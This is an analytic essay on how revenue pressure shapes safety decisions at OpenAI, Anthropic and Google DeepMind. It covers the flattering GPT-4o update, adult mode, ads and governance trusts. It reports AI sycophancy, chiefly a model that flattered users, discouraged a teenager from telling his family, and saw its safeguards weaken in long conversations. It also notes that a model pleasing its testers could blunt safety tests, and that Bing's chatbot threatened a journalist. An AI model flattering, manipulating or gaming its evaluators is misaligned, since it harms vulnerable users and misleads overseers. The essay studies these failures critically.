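| Honest answer | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

When *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, training starts to favour the flattering answer, although nobody at the lab has decided that flattery is good.

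OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of user approval. But staff who investigated it concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

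The company had a warning before the release. The two accounts together show what it knew about the new version, which staff called HH.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small group of users | They preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by specialists | It felt "off", too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going |
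| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released HH anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account identifies who made the final decision. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version within three days of completing the release.

That previous version was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged at the time. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. This choice is at least as revealing as the first, because OpenAI already knew about the fault.

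The episode fits the critics' argument that products change what an organisation rewards. In early 2023 OpenAI began to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley, who had previously worked at the technology companies Dropbox and Instacart, recalled that this was controversial among researchers, who asked why it mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

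Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and some of the people might have become ill anyway. OpenAI's own analysis of conversations later in 2025 found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users. With 800 million weekly users, that is

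0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people,

but it does not show how many of them ChatGPT had made worse.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The chatbot sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI, which acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. By March 2026 the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a death.

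The HH release therefore supports more than the claim about harm, because OpenAI let users' approval outweigh a warning from its own specialists in a safety decision. But the decision was about how the model treated its users, and neither account suggests that OpenAI skipped its tests for severe risks. The fault could still matter for those risks, because a model that learns to please its customers might also learn to please its testers, which would make its tests less informative.

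In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusions. Some users found it cold. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

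In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot. The memo shows that managers saw the safer model as a commercial problem, though it doesn't prove that the company weakened GPT-5's protections. OpenAI later planned to end outside developers' access to its ChatGPT version of GPT-4o on 16 February 2026, according to Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

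### Sexual content and companion chatbots

OpenAI had learned about emotional dependence long before ChatGPT. In 2020 one of its customers was Replika, an app that let people create AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

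Some staff thought it too risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be able to do as they liked. Replika and OpenAI stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger later told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

In October 2025 Altman reversed the policy and announced that verified adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He defended the plan by saying OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, pointed out that the company was already under scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on its users.

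OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes several obstacles. Engineers struggled to produce explicit material without illegal scenarios. Staff questioned what the feature had to do with the company's mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

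OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed "Adult Mode", and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The Decoder also reports that the age-estimation system mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. With 100 million users under 18 each week, that could have given 12 million of them access.

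Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who oversaw product policy, also spoke out against adult mode. OpenAI later fired her, though TechSpot notes that the company gave a different reason. Her dismissal is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punished dissent.

Safety and commercial objections to adult mode led to the same result. The advisers' unanimous opposition did not stop the project by itself, and The Next Web suggests that the investors' doubts may have been decisive. We would learn more from a case where the advisers objected and the investors expected to make a lot of money. OpenAI never released the feature, so it harmed no users, and the only known loss was the engineers' effort. Nothing suggests that the project affected a decision about severe risks.

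xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was more permissive. Its chatbot Grok has a "Spicy" mode, and people used Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. This is serious harm, much of it to people who had not chosen to use the product. It does not tell us whether xAI moved chips or staff away from severe risks to build it.

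In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as under 18, which is not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings (Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*). Two months later Common Sense Media reported that the safeguards were not working as promised (Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). This version relies on age estimates, so a teenager mistaken for an adult would not get its protections.

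### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 to people using the free version or Go, a cheap subscription. The ads appeared as sponsored links at the bottom of a chat. OpenAI chose them based on the conversation's topic, the person's past chats and the ads they had previously responded to. It promised that advertisers would not see anyone's chats and would receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

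Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI that month, doubted that it would keep its promises. John Battelle, who has written about the search business for many years, was also sceptical. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026), he compared OpenAI's modest start with the early ads on Google and Facebook, and noted that the company had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users.

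By 31 August, less than 200 days after its launch, the ad business was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year and had tens of thousands of advertisers (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In October OpenAI announced a test of larger ads with pictures, which would appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. It said that ads do not influence answers, and that it checks whether a conversation is suitable for ads to keep them away from emotionally vulnerable people (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

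The software that chooses ChatGPT's ads runs separately from the system that writes its answers. It converts the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for matching ads. A language model also uses the conversation to suggest candidates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The candidates then compete in an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

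Like an editorial firewall, this arrangement can keep an advertiser's bid from influencing a particular answer. But the same managers control both systems, and they could still train the chatbot to prolong conversations to show more ads. To avoid advertising to vulnerable people, OpenAI also has to judge who is vulnerable, and that is the kind of personal knowledge Hitzig feared an advertising business would exploit.

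Battelle has been right so far that the formats would expand, but none of these accounts shows that OpenAI has broken its rule about answers. Outsiders could test the rule by adapting the method Reuter and Zitzewitz used on financial magazines. They would ask ChatGPT to recommend products and check whether companies fare better in its recommendations after they start to advertise. The magazines that favoured advertisers depended heavily on a single industry, whereas advertising as a whole is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue, so no one industry should have much influence yet.

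OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access, which helps it spread the benefits of AI to more than a billion people. Spreading those benefits serves a mission as broad as OpenAI's, but does not by itself reduce severe risks. There is also no evidence that advertising has changed a decision about those risks or taken chips from people who work on them.

Anthropic promised in the same month to keep Claude free of advertising. This fits Dario Amodei's argument that selling attention gives a company bad incentives. But Anthropic gives up less revenue by forgoing ads than OpenAI would, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has a smaller free audience to offer advertisers. The promise shows that a lab can rule out one source of income in advance, but not that Anthropic would turn down business customers for the sake of safety.

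### What is known about safety teams' staff and chips

No public figures could settle whether products take resources from work on severe risks. The major labs do not regularly publish how many people, chips or days of testing they devote to severe risks, so outsiders cannot compare the months before a launch with the months after it. OpenAI's internal dashboard would allow at least part of that comparison for chips.

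The few known events happened too early to blame on OpenAI's newer products. The Superalignment team's shortage of chips and the departure of about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff both came before September 2024. The Sora app, adult mode and advertising came later, though ChatGPT was already on sale and could have contributed.

On the day OpenAI announced Sora's closure, it moved oversight of safety from Altman to Mark Chen, its chief research officer, and oversight of security to Greg Brockman. Axios reports that Altman wanted to focus on raising capital and securing computing power. The change might bring safety staff closer to the people who decide what to train, but it might also leave them answering to someone whose main job is to make models more capable. We can't tell which has happened without knowing whether Chen's safety staff gained or lost people and chips.

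Consumer products could also divert safety staff to product-related work without changing the number of people who work on safety. After the GPT-4o update, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had his team work on protecting vulnerable users. Other staff built reminders to take breaks, alerts for parents and systems that search conversations for signs of self-harm. OpenAI said people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice would become a bigger part of its safety work.

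Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff, of whom 80 work on severe risks and 20 on harm to users. It launches a companion chatbot and, to protect the new users, hires 30 more safety staff and moves 15 from severe risks. The lab could truthfully say that its safety staff had grown by 30 per cent, even though the number working on severe risks had fallen from 80 to 65.

A useful record of how consumer products affect a lab's safety work would list the staff, chips and testing days the lab devotes to severe risks each month, and compare them with the same figures for a lab that launched no product. Counting published safety papers would not be enough, because papers often appear long after the research and a lab can choose not to publish.

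### Faults that users exposed

Consumer products have sometimes helped safety work. In 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot made threats and told a journalist that it loved him, which led people at OpenAI to discuss how badly behaved models might manipulate people. Two years later, ChatGPT's users made the flattery in HH impossible to ignore within a weekend.

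OpenAI changed its rules as a result. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when users liked the model and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. If OpenAI keeps to this, specialists like those who warned about HH will have more power.

Having so many users also made new research possible. In 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. A more human-sounding voice made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more, but the result gave OpenAI a reason to worry about measuring success by how often people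 came back.

OpenAI could have learned much of this without exposing so many people to sycophancy. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI had told its own models to avoid it. OpenAI's specialists noticed the problem in HH before the public did, so users mainly made OpenAI act on what some of its staff already suspected.

Learning from users also works better for some faults than for others. Flattery shows up in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI could withdraw the model in about a day. If a lab learned from its users that a model could help make a biological weapon, it might be too late to prevent an attack, so the lab has to test for that ability before release, without customer complaints to prompt it.

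## Whether charters and trusts protect AI labs' missions from revenue pressure

When a lab's tests show that a model is too dangerous to sell, someone with authority over the company has to be willing to lose the sales. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted unusual legal structures to make that willingness more likely. DeepMind's founders asked Google for a similar structure for several years and did not get it.

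The table shows who formally holds the powers that would matter in such a dispute.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | A trust elects four of the seven; the founders control the vote for the rest | A nonprofit foundation appoints all of them | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; DeepMind has no independent one |
| Who can stop a release | Managers and the board | Managers, the board and the foundation's safety committee | Google's managers and Alphabet's board |
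| Who can sue over the mission | Shareholders with enough stock | Shareholders with enough stock, and two state attorneys general | Nobody, because the mission has no legal force |
| Who can change the rules | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust | The foundation and the company, which must warn Delaware's attorney general of major changes | Alphabet |

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists what its directors have to balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose. The law does not specify how much weight each should get. A court will normally accept any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it.

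Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. They need 2 per cent of the shares or, once the company is on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, 2 per cent was worth $19.3 billion. At $83 a share, the price at which it went public in November, the threshold was

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = about 24,100 shares.

The listing therefore let many more people sue Anthropic over its mission. People who own no shares still can't use this law, even if a model harms them.

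### Anthropic's trustees, founders and employees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who elect a majority of the company's board. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes them as independent and insulated from any financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic chose the first trustees, but trustees now choose their own successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for information, but it may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets.

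The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than one for AI safety.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, on terms Anthropic has not disclosed. The company must at least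 warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The directors chosen by the trust have not always been a majority of the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive breaks ties, so if the two groups had disagreed about a release, Dario Amodei would normally have decided it. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

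Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust in August to become chief global affairs officer at Anthropic, which the trust oversees. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper. But a trustee who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and a rule against hiring recent trustees would remove that reason.

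The founders have a separate source of power. Lichtenberg (2026) describes Anthropic's five classes of shares in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One a share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
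| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders keep their voting majority no matter how many shares Anthropic sells. If most of them cannot agree, their votes follow those of the public shareholders. The arrangement ends once it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow down a hostile buyer.

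It has never been clear how easily others could overrule the trustees. The original rules allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and his co-authors called this a failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

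Employees who own shares would lose money if the trust stopped a profitable model, though many of them joined because of the mission. The founders have more at stake, since each has about 240 million shares, worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, but that would still leave each with about $4 billion.

Anthropic's trust has more formal power than the independent directors of The Times, who could refuse a new editor but could not choose the board. Both safeguards depend on outsiders being willing to oppose the people who run the company, and there is no publicly known case of Anthropic's trustees doing so.

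### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors and capped their returns. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their original investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to lose money, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

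The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because the employees and Microsoft could take away the people and money that OpenAI needed. The episode is weaker evidence about whether directors would choose safety over revenue, since they did not give a safety dispute as their reason. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would mean it had no chance to stop the release beforehand.

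In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of its for-profit subsidiary. It dropped the idea the following May after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 per cent of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

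Delaware's attorney general announced conditions for OpenAI that are stricter than ordinary public benefit law. When the company's directors decide safety or security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board.

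This committee has a clearer power over releases than Anthropic's trust does. But when the arrangement began, all the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have had to overrule themselves. The foundation also holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, so a decision to forgo revenue could leave it with less to spend. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests.

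### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders had Google promise not to use their technology for weapons and to set up an ethics board, but Google never disclosed who sat on the board.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its accounts for that year show that Alphabet waived £1.1 billion of its debts.

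Google's advertising revenue initially let DeepMind spend years on games and biology without having to sell anything. That freedom depended on Google's priorities, which changed when ChatGPT became popular. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and assigned the combined lab to build Gemini.

In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still led it, was one of two executives who announced the change, citing global competition. He may have changed his mind since 2014, so the announcement is not clear evidence that Google overruled him. An independent DeepMind would also have needed funding, and might have sold products to get it, as OpenAI did.

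### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. The company promised to pause if a model was about to become too capable for the safeguards in place. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

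Kaplan's argument is about rivals, not customers, and a lab funded by donations could make it too. But revenue made the promise harder to keep, because a company that stopped releasing better models would risk losing customers who want the best one, while still owing tens of billions of dollars for computing power. Competition and revenue pressure could each explain the decision, and Anthropic's leaders may not know how much each one influenced them.

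An agreement binding every major lab would help distinguish competition from revenue as explanations. Under it, Anthropic would lose much less business to rivals by pausing, though it would still have to pay for its chips. If Anthropic supported such an agreement and accepted strict terms, competition would look like the better explanation. If it found reasons to object to the terms, critics could more plausibly blame its revenue.

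Anthropic's legal structure allowed the board to amend the policy after consulting the trust, without needing the trust's consent. The trust can request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This should make it better informed, but it would still have to act through the directors.

### OpenAI's revenue memo

On 3 December 2026 Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that its "North Star" would be time-discounted revenue. 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report, explains this as the present value of the income a project is likely to bring in. The usual formula is

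present value = revenue ÷ (1 + *d*)^*t*,

where *d* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the money arrives. The table uses invented projects and rates.

| Project | Value at 20% a year | Value at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $100 million in six months | $91 million | $82 million |
| Earns $150 million in two years | $104 million | $67 million |
| Safety research that earns nothing | 0 | 0 |

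A higher discount rate makes the quick project look better, and no choice of rate helps the safety research, so somebody has to protect that research by a different rule.

Brockman also wanted most projects to aim for something like six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). He made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development and for keeping OpenAI's reasoning models at the frontier, which he expects to be the main basis of revenue for the next two years. Neither exception covers safety research, though OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve its problem when it set up the team in 2023.

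In the memo, Brockman also told staff to accept pressures that make the company better run, but to "resist those which get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). He gave them a number for judging revenue but no comparable measure for the mission. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that this could draw effort away from safety work.

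OpenAI's switch from weekly users to revenue as its main measure could be good for users. Concern about how often people came back was part of the reason it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and staff who no longer have to increase usage for its own sake have less reason to make a chatbot hard to leave. But OpenAI still plans to add to its 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a person familiar with the matter. Only about one in twelve of those users pays for a subscription, and the rest are an audience for advertising.

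The memo is too recent for its effect on safety work to be known. Delaware's conditions might not apply to it, because they govern how directors decide questions of safety and security, and a general instruction about which projects to start may not count as such a question. The rules at The Times had a similar gap, which left Murdoch in control of the budget.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

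The best evidence that a lab will give up money for its principles comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the company to drop its limits on military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages military contractors from using its products.

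Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

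The contract was worth less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year. The designation threatened much more. Wired reported in March that Anthropic had told a court the dispute could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. That estimate is hard to check because the company's sales grew so fast anyway. The refusal also won it some customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within days.

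Anthropic did not give way to a customer that threatened its income, which counts somewhat against resource dependence theory. But the Pentagon was only one customer among thousands, so the case also supports defenders who want labs to have many sources of revenue. Anthropic might have behaved differently if the Pentagon bought half its tokens.

Anthropic's managers made this decision, and there is no sign that the trust had to force them. The structure may still have helped by making it harder for impatient investors to replace them. Anthropic designed the trust to protect its mission from shareholders, so the trust could do nothing about the government. The dispute was about what customers may do with Claude, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would delay a model that its own safety staff thought too dangerous.

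### OpenAI delays its listing

OpenAI had been expected to follow Anthropic onto the stock market in 2026, but put it off until 2027. In September, Altman said the company wanted to deal with growing safety concerns while it was still private. He said people should be happy that OpenAI was willing "to not just like race ahead".

But OpenAI already had financial reasons to delay going public. Yildirim recalls a Wall Street Journal report from May that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, was worried about missed revenue targets and large spending commitments, and had privately suggested waiting until 2027. In August, Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if its growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman gave his safety explanation about three weeks later.

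A company can have two good reasons for the same decision. If safety was OpenAI's main reason, we would expect it to have used the extra time to do something new shareholders would have disliked, such as holding back a model for several months. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that safety was the main reason. The December memo, which focuses on revenue to prepare the company for shareholders, is evidence against it.

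Reports that OpenAI paused a large training run in August 2026 should carry little weight until someone establishes why and for how long. A lab might pause a run because the model was behaving dangerously, but also because chips had failed or the results were disappointing. A safety pause that delayed a product OpenAI badly wanted would be much better evidence than the delayed listing.

### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

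Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50, 34 per cent above the $83 offer price, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97 (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

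Anthropic gave investors an unusually frank warning before they bought its public shares. It told them in its filing that holders of those shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders, and that AI posed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to sound as normal as possible.

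In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts who spoke to the Associated Press said the filing leaves Anthropic a lot of freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other interests. The legal form therefore permits a board to turn down money but does not require it to.

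There are few precedents. Listed public benefit corporations such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are far smaller than the leading AI labs. Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto had no legal force.

Before the listing, Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund for charitable donations and perhaps for people who lose their jobs to AI. At the offer price, the shares were worth about $70 billion. The fund could do a great deal of good, but it is separate from the safety of Anthropic's models. Like OpenAI's foundation, it becomes richer when its company's shares rise.

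Shareholders without control can still affect Anthropic by selling their shares. A lower share price would make its staff poorer, make it harder to recruit, and force it to give up more of the company each time it raised money. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) points out that the filing shows $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, so Anthropic will probably need to raise more. If the trustees elected a more cautious board next year, that board could not cancel those contracts without paying to do so.

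### What the critics concluded in November 2026

In the week of the listing, Lévesque published a comparison of the three companies for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the technology industry. The comparison is useful because the companies differ in legal form but need similar amounts of money. Lévesque finds that all three nevertheless end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

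Anthropic put a large amount of revenue at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI shelved a model it could have sold, so the "any" in Lévesque's claim is too strong. A weaker version fits the evidence better. When a lab has given up money, its managers have chosen to do so, and there is no publicly known case in which a trust, foundation or court made them.

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

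The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all object to the same thing. The statement also does not show that Anthropic's products caused the behaviour the signers condemned, since a lab could race because its leaders fear what would happen if someone else won.

Six days later Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. In these replies, neither company committed to a particular delay. Anthropic's answer also points to a gap in any veto over releases, which would not stop a lab from using a dangerous model for its own research.

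### Whether business revenue avoids the problem

Anthropic has no video feed, companion chatbot or advertising, so it offers a rough test of whether a lab can escape revenue pressure by avoiding them. Unlike OpenAI, it did not have to decide whether to allow erotica in a product used by teenagers, or spend scarce chips on a video app that lost money.

But Anthropic was selling mainly to businesses when it gave up its promise to pause. If competition was the reason, its choice of customers may have added to the pressure, because businesses want the most capable model. Brockman makes a similar connection in his memo, where he expects frontier reasoning models to bring in most of OpenAI's money. A successful business product gives a lab a reason to build more powerful models sooner, which matters more for severe risks than an entertainment product's temptation to waste chips or exploit users.

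Business customers can also make demands that a video app's users cannot. The Pentagon could cancel a contract and had the legal power to discourage others from buying. Respectable customers also do not guarantee that a company will behave well. The lender Compartamos served the poor women it existed to help, but it still faced criticism for what it charged them.

The choice of product therefore changes which part of the mission is under pressure. A lab that sells only to businesses needs less protection against trying to hold people's attention and more against releasing a better model before it has finished testing it. Of the three structures, only OpenAI's explicitly empowers an outside body to stop a release for safety, and that body's members have not yet shown publicly that they would block a model the company needed to sell.
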